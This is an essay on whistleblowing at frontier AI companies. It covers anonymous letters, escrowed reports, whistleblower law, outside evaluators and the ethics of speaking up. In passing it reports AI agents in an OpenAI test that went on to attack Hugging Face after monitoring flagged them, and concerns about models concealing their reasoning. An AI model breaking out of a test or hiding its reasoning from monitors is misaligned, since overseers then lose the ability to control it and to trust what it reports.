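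Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disliked this vagueness. His organisation expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. He noted that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of tests or machines that replace humanity. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would introduce it by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less influential signers.

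Critics also asked why the executives didn't stop, since they ran the companies. Others suspected the large laboratories of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors, or doubted that China would slow down. The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable answer to the demand that one company stop alone, but it doesn't excuse a company from measures it can take on its own, such as better monitoring of its own tests. None of the 1,386 people who eventually signed committed their employer to such measures.

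### Checking signers without exposing them

Readers have little reason to trust a letter with anonymous signers if anybody can sign it. Somebody therefore has to see proof that each signer works at OpenAI, and keep that proof from her employer because it also identifies her.

For *We Will Not Be Divided*, the organisers checked that every signer was a current employee and let each choose whether to be named. Engadget reported in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* that the organisers had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. The public saw the verified number of signers and the names of roughly half of them. The employers could not get the other names unless an organiser disclosed them, lost the list or received a court order for it.

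Each method of checking has risks. A link sent to a work email address shows that the person can open that mailbox, but her employer can usually see the message. She could instead photograph her staff badge on a personal phone. This keeps the exchange off the company's systems, but the organiser then has a picture that could leak. Deleting the proof after checking it reduces that risk, but readers must then trust that the check took place, because nobody can repeat it.

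The *Right to Warn* letter listed each anonymous signer by company and by whether the person still worked there. This told readers how close the signers were to the events without making them much easier to identify, since OpenAI had hundreds of employees. A description like "Anonymous, current member of the Superalignment team" would have been more persuasive but would have protected the signer far less.

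The signatures on *A Right to Warn* also show who felt they needed anonymity. Four of the five current employees who signed stayed anonymous, compared with two of the eight former employees. Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, worked at Google DeepMind, while most of the group's complaints concerned OpenAI.

Across the four letters, current employees hid their names more often the more the letter challenged their employer. Of those who signed, 80% hid their names when asking companies to stop silencing critics, about 50% when asking companies to refuse a powerful customer, 24% when asking a government, with their employers' blessing, for tools, and apparently none when demanding their boss's return. Four letters are too few to establish a rule, and a different sign-up form could have changed the figures.

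The 24% share of anonymous signatures is perhaps the most surprising of these figures. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signers on the first evening, when it had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Some of the 267 may have feared the public or the government more than their managers, and others may have expected attitudes at their company to change. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed two months later, had signed under her own name.

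### How much several reports prove

So far the letters have mattered mostly as protection for their signers. They can also persuade, and how much weight a board or regulator should give them depends on where each signer's belief came from.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding dangerous test results, and then an employee reports that it is. Because people sometimes misread results or bear grudges, such a report is only three times as likely if the charge is true as if it's false. By Bayes' rule, the regulator triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

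Two more employees now report the same thing. If each of them found out independently, the regulator triples the odds with each report, and they become 9 to 9 and then 27 to 9. But if they only heard it from the first employee, their reports don't change the odds.

| Reports received | Independent | All repeating one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

Most real cases fall between these columns. Three engineers who separately judge the same log are unlikely to make the same careless mistake, but if the log is wrong, all three will be wrong. A regulator would learn more from a fourth employee who had never seen the log and had noticed something odd on the company's servers. The most useful question to ask each person is therefore how they know about the problem.

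The regulator should also ask who else saw the evidence. Suppose ten employees did, and each would report with a probability of 30% if the charge were true and 10% if it were false. Each report is three times as likely if the charge is true, but each silence counts slightly against the charge. If three employees report and seven stay silent, the probability that the charge is true is about 34%, compared with 75% if the regulator counts only the reports.

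Fear of retaliation changes this calculation. If retaliation is so likely that an employee would report only 3% of the time when the charge is true and 1% when it's false, silence is very weak evidence that the charge is false, and a company that frightens its staff can't fairly cite it. Three reports out of ten employees would then bring the probability that the charge is true to 72%, even though the other seven kept quiet.

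A joint letter is usually closer to the right-hand column of the table than its length suggests, because everyone signs the same text, often after seeing that respected colleagues have signed. A thousand signatures are strong evidence that a thousand people were willing to support the text, but much weaker evidence that its claims are true. The 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn* might have persuaded more readers with separate accounts of what each had seen, if their confidentiality agreements had allowed it.

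### Holding reports until they match

Employees who want to give separate accounts still face the problem of who goes first, which an information escrow is meant to solve. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a trusted intermediary hold a sensitive report and pass it on only under conditions its writer had set in advance. Their main example was sexual harassment, where a victim may be willing to complain only if she isn't the only one.

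It works in four steps:

1. An employee writes down what she knows while she still remembers it, and the holder records the date.
2. She sets a condition, such as "release this only if two other people report the same problem".
3. The holder compares her report with later ones. Meanwhile, neither the company nor her colleagues learn that it exists.
4. When enough reports match, the holder releases them all at the same moment, to the recipient that the writers chose.

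Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have each seen a test result that alarms them, and each would report it only if two others did. Without an escrow, nobody goes first. With one, Ana deposits a report on Monday and Ben deposits his on Wednesday. The escrow holder sends neither to the board, because Ana and Ben each still need one more person to report. When Chloe deposits hers on Friday, all three conditions are met, and the holder sends the three reports to the board.

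In the earlier team of three, a member who spoke alone lost 8, and she needed to think each of the others at least 61% likely to join her before speaking. With a perfect escrow, she loses nothing if the others hold back, so she should deposit a report even if she thinks they are unlikely to join her.

People can also set different conditions. If Dev works on the same team but wants four others to report with him, the holder can release the other three reports and leave his sealed. The holder looks for the largest group whose members would all accept a group of that size. An escrow can help even when everyone in a workforce is waiting for one other person to speak, because any two deposits are enough for release.

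*Pacing the Frontier* worked partly in this way. It had more than 1,100 signatures on the day it appeared, so most signers had probably committed while it was circulating privately. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to Willison, and the final total was 1,386, including 394 people from OpenAI. No one had to be the only name on a public list, but whoever handled the draft could see who was interested, and every signer had to accept the same wording.

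An escrow keeps the accounts separate. Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote theirs without reading one another's, so a regulator can treat the accounts as more nearly independent and move its estimate towards 75%. If they had agreed to deposit matching reports, this advantage would shrink, though the escrow would still protect each of them from being the only one to come forward.

Callisto, an American nonprofit, applied this idea to reports of sexual assault. It began in 2015 on college campuses, where a student could save a dated record of an assault and ask Callisto to send it to the college only if another student named the same attacker. In a later version, a match goes to a lawyer, who contacts each person separately and explains their options. Neither has to do anything, and they learn each other's identity only if both agree.

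Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, applies matching to workplaces, especially in technology. An insider can deposit a concern in an encrypted digital safe and see whether others from the same company deposit something related. Lawyers can then help them decide what to do. An employee with only one piece of a story has a reason to deposit it, because someone else may have the rest.

Before the Hugging Face attack, people at OpenAI each knew a different part of what was going wrong. If they had all used such a service, a lawyer might have been the first person to see the parts together. But this assumes that they would have thought to deposit something, and staff who decided that the test could continue had no reason to write to a whistleblowing charity about it.

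Even with an escrow, people may still be tempted to leave the work to others. If ten people have seen a result and three reports would be enough, each may hope three colleagues will deposit theirs. The temptation is weaker than with open speech because depositing a report is much less risky, but writing a careful one still takes an evening, and nobody can be certain it will stay secret.

### How an escrow can fail

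The most serious danger is delay. Suppose an engineer deposited a report about the message board on June 28, the day after a monitoring tool raised the alarm, and asked the holder to wait for one matching report. If the chance of a match was 10% each week, she would have had a 19% chance of one within two weeks, by which time the agents were attacking Hugging Face. The chance would have risen to 65% over ten weeks, but a match in September would have come too late.

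It helps to give the report an expiry date. She could tell the holder to contact her again after five days, or to send the report without her name if no match has arrived. The terms she sets should depend on the danger as well as on her fear. A pattern of exaggerated test scores can wait for a second witness, but an experiment that is running now usually can't. She may also feel she has done her part once the holder has the report, and stop looking for a manager who might listen.

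An escrow also depends on its holder keeping deposits secret. Hackers might break in, a court might demand the records, or an employee of the service might talk. Suppose that in the team of three there is a 5% chance that the holder exposes a depositor before any match, and that she then loses 8, the same as if she had spoken alone. She should deposit only if she thinks each of the other two is at least 25% likely to deposit too. That threshold is still far lower than the 61% she needs for speaking openly. But if the risk of exposure is 30%, the threshold rises to 70%, and the escrow is riskier for her than speaking openly.

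She probably can't estimate that risk well. A charity with friendly staff and poor security looks much like one with good security. Encryption reduces the number of people she has to trust. In 2020, Venkat Arun and colleagues described an escrow divided among several organisations so that no single one could open a report. Such designs can't protect her if she writes the report on a company laptop.

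Matching reports is also harder for AI safety than for assault. Callisto can compare the phone numbers or social media pages of the people students accuse, but "the monitoring is inadequate" could refer to a dozen things at a company that tests many models. The holder has to match reports loosely enough to connect two employees who describe the same problem in different words, but strictly enough to avoid connecting people with unrelated complaints.

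Loose matching can produce false matches even when there are few reports. Twenty reports from the same company form 190 possible pairs. If any two unrelated reports have a 1% chance of looking alike, the holder should expect about two false matches. An automatic release could then expose four people, none of whom has the support they asked for. A lawyer who reads both reports and calls each writer before any release would catch most of these mistakes, but this would add another delay and another person who knows the secret.

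A company might also create a false match. A manager who suspects that someone has complained about a model could deposit a fake complaint about the same model and wait to see who is matched with it. The holder can make this harder by verifying that each depositor is an employee, but a manager would pass that check. This is a strong reason for lawyers to speak to each person separately before introducing anyone.

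Finally, a successful match can expose everyone in it to dismissal at the same time. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers over one letter. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each face a 20% risk of dismissal and the company decides about each of them separately, the chance that all three lose their jobs is less than 1%. If it treats them as a group, that chance is 20%. Ana's own risk is the same either way, but the company is more likely to lose everyone who was willing to object to the result if it treats them as a group.

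Large numbers give some protection against retaliation. OpenAI could hardly have dismissed 747 of its 770 employees in 2023, but almost any company can replace three. Whoever holds the reports can also release them without names, so that managers have to answer the evidence before they know whom to blame. If only five people had access to the test, though, managers will soon guess who reported it.

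## What law and company channels protect

Once managers have guessed who reported a test result, what they can legally do to her depends on where she works, what she reported and whom she told. Suppose our engineer works in San Francisco for a large AI company. Her team finds that a new model will plan cyberattacks for anyone with a little extra prompting, and she expects this to cause tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company publishes the result honestly, adds safeguards that she thinks are easy to bypass and sets a release date. As far as she can tell, all of this is legal.

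California has a general whistleblower law and a newer AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York and the European Union have their own rules, and a bill is pending in the US Congress. The table applies each of these to her case, assuming where necessary that she works in a place it covers.

| Rule | Does it cover her? | Does it cover this release? | Whom can she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
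| California's general law | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes it breaks a law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| SB 53's protection for reports of danger | Only if her job includes managing certain risks | Probably not | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues |
| New York's labour law | Yes | Probably | A manager or a public body |
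| European Union rules | Yes | Only if it breaches the EU's AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Yes | Probably | A manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |

### Two laws in California

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general whistleblower law matters most to staff at frontier companies, because most of those companies have their headquarters there. The law forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal, even if she turns out to be wrong. But our engineer doesn't think anyone has broken a law, so she has nothing to report under it. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for a safety warning might qualify, but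 even a lawyer often can't predict whether it will.

SB 53 gives employees more to report because it places new duties on companies. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If our engineer's company had promised in its plan not to release a model with these test results, the release would break the law, and the general law would protect any employee who reported it. Employees would have little to report if the plan made few commitments. In January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others have probably joined it since.

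SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is enormous. *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, requires a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

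Our engineer fears attacks that people would direct, and she expects them to cause far less than $1 billion of damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an attack directed by people wouldn't count, however large, and that a risk of 49 deaths also seems to fall short. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a disaster many times worse than the break-in.

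To have this protection, she must also be an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The phrase might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Jacob Coxon's pretraining work at OpenAI might not have qualified him.

Neither law protects contractors who test models. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late amendments. The word "illusion" seems fair for contractors but too harsh for employees, who can now report a company that ignores its own safety plan.

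SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive the summaries. The company must also give all staff written notice of their rights each year, which should help the many who don't know their company's policy.

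An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" there is a serious danger. If her name leaks, she may have no claim for retaliation even though she used the channel correctly.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. An employee can seek damages and an injunction, and the text that the California Legislature passed also lets a court award her legal fees if she wins.

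### New York, the European Union and Britain

Our engineer would have better protection in New York. The state's labour law covers contractors as well as employees. It protects reasonable reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if only one person is in danger. She would normally have to give her employer a chance to fix the problem before telling a public body, unless the danger was imminent and serious.

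From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act seems to contain no whistleblower protection, but the state's labour law already protects employees who report a breach of any law.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. That act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so weak safeguards might breach EU law even if they are legal in California. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

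The European rules are also the only ones in the table that can protect someone who goes public. They apply if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report to the authorities. But member states enforce these rules through their own courts. A researcher in San Francisco can send an anonymous report to the EU's AI Office, but a European court is unlikely to restore her job in California.

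Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who report a concern if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. This applies even if no one has broken a law.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Our engineer could probably use it, because she can point to a particular model, a test result and a way around the safeguards.

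In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call this bill the strongest current proposal, and note that courts have not required a danger to be an imminent catastrophe to count as substantial and specific. The danger must still be specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms or disclosures to the media. Coxon's posts about the race between AI companies would probably be unprotected for both reasons. AIWI supports the bill but wants it to also cover outside evaluators contracted to test models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

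The bill does not seem to have passed by early December 2026. In late September, its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending in November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But a July vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill failed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

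If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will then control both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for AI legislation but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

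Some employees may already have federal protection. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) describes a law that began with defence contractors and now applies to all government contracts. The law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as fraud, so staff at OpenAI or Google, which both have Pentagon contracts, might try to use it. It is unclear whether a court would apply it to a model these companies sell to ordinary customers.

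### What each side has to prove

The result of a retaliation case can depend on who has to prove what. The federal bill's rule comes from a law that protects airline workers, and California's is similar. The employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The European rule is more generous to the employee. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

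Suppose the company dismisses our engineer for sending a work file through a forbidden app. She proves that her complaint played some part, but on the evidence there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed a colleague who hadn't complained for the same thing. If the company only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would win. "Clear and convincing" has no official percentage, but if a judge takes it to mean about 75%, the company loses. The higher standard would help employees in disputes like the OpenAI dismissals, where the company says it found a real violation. But in cases with evidence like this, six out of ten of the companies that lost would have dismissed the person anyway.

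Anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove. If an engineer reports anonymously through a hotline and her managers say they never knew it was her, she has to prove that they did. Putting her name on the complaint would make her easier to punish, but it would also make it easier to show why the company punished her.

### Why a later remedy does little today

Under the federal bill, a dismissed employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the company to court if she had no final decision after 180 days. An H-1B holder has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If the employee won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The company couldn't force her into private arbitration first, which has delayed the SpaceX engineers for years.

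Suppose dismissal costs our engineer $1.2 million in unvested shares, and a legal claim gives her a 50% chance of recovering that amount after four years. If she discounts future money by about 10% a year, the claim is worth roughly $410,000 to her when she is dismissed. With a 30% risk of dismissal, the claim reduces her expected loss from speaking from $360,000 to about $237,000. A court might award more if it counted the shares as lost pay and doubled them. But she couldn't use any award to pay rent or a lawyer during those four years.

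Such a law may do more good by preventing dismissals than by compensating people for them. If fear of a lawsuit halved the risk to 15%, her expected loss would fall to about $119,000. An early injunction could also help, because a judge might order the company to take her back while the case continued.

These protections don't stop the release. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken a law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course. An engineer who is sure of her legal protection may still doubt that her report would achieve anything.

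### The case for and against rewards

Some American laws provide payments to whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. A payment of that size would be worth more than our engineer's shares and would make it easier to find a lawyer willing to work for part of the reward.

Rewards can also change when people speak. The commission pays for original information, so a person who waits for a colleague to report may lose the award to that colleague. In a volunteer's dilemma, a large enough reward for the first report could lead people to try to report first instead of waiting for each other.

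The federal AI bill includes no rewards. Legal 500 notes that employees might still use the False Claims Act if their company has defrauded the government, for example by selling it a product with false claims about its AI. That law would pay our engineer nothing for warning about a release that involved no such fraud.

A reward for her would be hard to design. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million, so at the same percentages she would get at most $300,000, a quarter of what she could lose in shares. If the company had broken no law, there would be no penalty and so no reward. And if larger disasters led to larger fines, someone might make more money by reporting after the harm than before it.

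Financial rewards can attract exaggerated claims and make a sincere person look greedy. They may also lead employees to take a problem to a regulator when their manager could have fixed it quickly. A fund that paid legal bills and replaced lost income would avoid much of this, since nobody would get rich from it. But it would give employees less incentive to be the first to report, and officials would still have to decide which warnings deserved support.

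### What companies promise their staff

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel but does not require them to publish its rules. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index noted that OpenAI published it only after the scandal over its exit contracts. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, protection from retaliation and a route to the board if a report concerned the officer in charge.

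The index gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, and no company scored above a C+. These grades cover safety in general, so they are only a rough guide to how the companies treat people who complain. It would be more useful to know how many reports each company received, how many led to changes, and how many of the people who filed reports still worked there a year later. No frontier company seems to publish all of these numbers.

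Companies have good reasons to limit what staff disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. The Institute for Law & AI adds that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers.

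These reasons apply much less to a confidential report to officials. But federal trade secret law gives immunity for such a report only if it is made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and our engineer suspects none. The proposed federal act would protect only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so her company might argue that the act doesn't protect her if she gives officials secret test results. She could leave out the technical details, but officials would then have less reason to believe her.

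### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

Less would depend on our engineer if an outsider could read the same test results. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

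If OpenAI had made a similar arrangement by June, an evaluator might have read the alert about the message board and disagreed with the staff who let the test continue. He would have had no OpenAI shares to lose and no teammates whose release he was delaying. If he had missed the alert, an employee would have needed only to tell him, in one sentence, which log to read, and he could have raised the problem as his own finding.

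METR's staff can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture matters because the researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about designs that reveal less of a model's reasoning. An evaluator may notice that a model has begun to write down less of its reasoning, but may not learn why, or whether Anthropic is considering a design that would write down even less.

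Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic gives considerably less freedom to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that conducts a narrower review and needs permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

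METR is also one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice on his blog but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

The companies choose their own evaluators, and no law requires them to let any in. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a company shouldn't have other significant business with it. METR is a nonprofit and has less to gain commercially, but it needs access to do this work and could lose that access by embarrassing the company.

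Six people also can't read everything a frontier company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell predicts that they will spend most of their time just keeping up. They will often need an employee to tell them where to look. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff have reasons to be careful, because Apollo Research must report unapproved contacts and Tomek Korbak was dismissed after working with METR.

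The law offers little protection to an employee who talks to an evaluator. SB 53, as reproduced on FindLaw, protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A METR researcher is none of these, even when working in the company's office. Lawmakers could add such evaluators to the list.

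## Whether an employee has a duty to speak alone

An employee may be right to tell an outside evaluator about a danger even if she has no legal protection. It is harder to say whether she would be wrong to keep quiet. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over engineering cases such as the Challenger disaster, in which people inside an organisation knew of a danger that the public did not.

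### De George's conditions

Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the best-known answer, a rule of thumb by the business ethicist Richard De George. An engineer or other worker in a large corporation may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concern;
3. they have not satisfied her, and she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

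De George thought that two more conditions had to hold before she was obliged to go public:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong;
5. she has strong evidence that making the information public will prevent the harm.

If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had also gone to the board and the board had ignored them, De George would have allowed them to tell a newspaper, provided the harm they feared was serious. But they would have had no duty to do so. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, they probably could not have convinced an impartial observer, because the logs were confidential and showed only signs of trouble. They also had no strong evidence that a newspaper story would make OpenAI change its tests.

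The condition about evidence perversely means that the more tightly a company restricts its documents, the less its staff owe the public, because they can meet the condition less often. An employee could copy the documents, but that would break her contract and give the company a reason to dismiss her.

Uncertainty about whether a disaster will happen is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the evidence only has to show that the company's policy is wrong. If test results show a 2% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, the release would kill 20 people on average. An impartial observer could call the release wrong while still expecting no attack. But the observer has to trust the 2% estimate, and a test report is unlikely to settle the matter when experts disagree about whether the risk is 2% or one in a million.

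A later version of De George's criteria, from 1990 and listed in *The De George Criteria*, requires less certainty of success. The employee needs only a reasonable chance of succeeding, so a warning with a one-in-five chance of stopping a release might qualify. Under either version, nobody has a duty to speak when a board would listen to three people but not to one. Each of the three can truthfully say that her own warning would fail, even though together they could stop the release.

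*Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes a 2005 textbook in which Martin and Schinzinger, writing on engineering ethics, hold that whenever whistleblowing is permissible, "there is also an obligation to whistleblow". This view would oblige many more people to speak, including some with weak evidence.

### Davis and complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that accounts like De George's, which he calls the standard theory, conflict with what we know about real whistleblowers. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* sets out the idea behind these accounts, that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so without sacrificing much. But whistleblowers usually sacrifice a lot, so this duty would rarely apply to them. Many also speak too late to prevent harm, and some expose wrongs, such as a falsified record, that put nobody in danger.

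Davis tests his argument on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching Challenger in January 1986. After the shuttle broke apart and killed seven astronauts, he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. The company treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly about its part in the disaster, according to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*. Testifying harmed him greatly and could not save the crew, so it is hard to explain under the standard theory why he might have had a duty to do it.

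Davis bases the duty on what the whistleblower has helped to do. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his remark that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". In his account, a person who freely works for an organisation must reveal what she knows if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She doesn't have to show that speaking will succeed.

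This account puts more pressure on an evaluator at an AI company than on most of her colleagues. If managers cite her tests as proof that a model is safe, and she knows the tests were too weak to prove it, her silence helps them mislead people. A recruiter at the same company contributes much less directly. That difference seems right, but the account also implies something strange, which is that a cleaner who finds a memo about a dangerous release could throw it away with a clear conscience because she has no part in the wrong.

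The employee still needs good evidence of a serious wrong, and that is hard to have when she and her managers disagree only about the size of the risk.

Defenders of the standard theory say that Davis has misunderstood it. Davis takes De George's conditions to be enough for a duty but not necessary for one. If so, Boisjoly could have had a duty for some other reason, and his case shows only that the theory is incomplete. But De George wrote that his two extra conditions "have to be fulfilled", which suggests that they are necessary.

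### Speaking up as part of the job

*Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2018) argues that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can deserve praise but is not a duty, and that it becomes one when it is part of an organisation's ordinary practices of public accountability. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (Bocchiola and Ceva) describes whistleblowing as part of an "ethics of office", under which officeholders share responsibility for noticing and correcting their institution's wrongdoing.

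An evaluator who reports a failed test would then be doing her job, like an auditor who refuses to approve false accounts, rather than acting as a hero or a traitor. This view works best in an organisation that accepts that it is accountable to the public. A frontier AI company is usually a private business, though California now requires the largest to publish safety plans and follow them. If a company has no working channel for raising concerns, its staff can do little to fulfil a duty to use one, and an employee who objects is again dissenting alone.

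*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises a related account by Ceva and Ferretti, arguing that disclosure should remain a last resort and that people lower in a hierarchy have less responsibility because they have less power to resist. By that reasoning, a vice president who could postpone a release has more responsibility than a junior evaluator who can only ask for a delay.

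Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, suggest using both ideas together, one for extraordinary acts of conscience and the other for an organisation's routine self-correction. That seems sensible, because emailing the safety committee should be routine, but few people would want evaluators to contact newspapers routinely.

### How much one person must give up

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) observes that people tend to call someone who goes public either a traitor or a hero. *Whistle-blowing and morality* argues that whistleblowing can't be both mandatory and heroic, because a hero does more than duty requires. That isn't quite right, since we call firefighters heroic for doing a dangerous job they are obliged to do. But firefighters accept the danger when they join, and they have training, equipment and a crew. Our engineer, who would face an expected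 loss of $360,000 by speaking first, never agreed to take such a risk.

The usual reply is that lives matter more than shares. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. To apply this to the engineer, we have to guess how likely the release is to lead to deaths, how many people would die, and how likely her warning is to stop it. If the release has a 1% chance of leading to 1,000 deaths, and her warning has a 5% chance of stopping it, the warning saves half a life on average. If the attack would kill a million people instead, the warning saves an average of 500 lives.

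Reasonable people could disagree about whether she must risk money her family depends on when the expected toll is half a life, but her silence is very hard to defend when it is 500 lives. The whole difference comes from an uncheckable estimate of how many people an imagined attack would kill. The appeal to numbers is therefore most persuasive when it has the least evidence behind it, which is a good reason to want something like De George's condition about documents.

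The appeal to numbers may also demand too much of everyone else. Anyone with $360,000 in savings could save lives by giving it to an effective charity, but few people think that all such savers have a duty to do so. The engineer differs from these savers because she helped build the thing that threatens people, and because only a handful of others know about the threat, whereas millions of people could give to the charity.

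### When others fail to act

Singer held that other people's failure to help does not excuse us from helping. Liam Murphy disagreed, arguing in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to sacrifice more for others than she would if everyone did their share.

In the earlier example, the engineer's expected loss was $240,000 if a colleague signed the complaint with her and $360,000 if she spoke alone. If the colleague refuses, Murphy would not require her to bear the extra $120,000, though she may still have a duty to do something less costly, such as report anonymously. Singer would say she should speak alone if enough lives were at stake.

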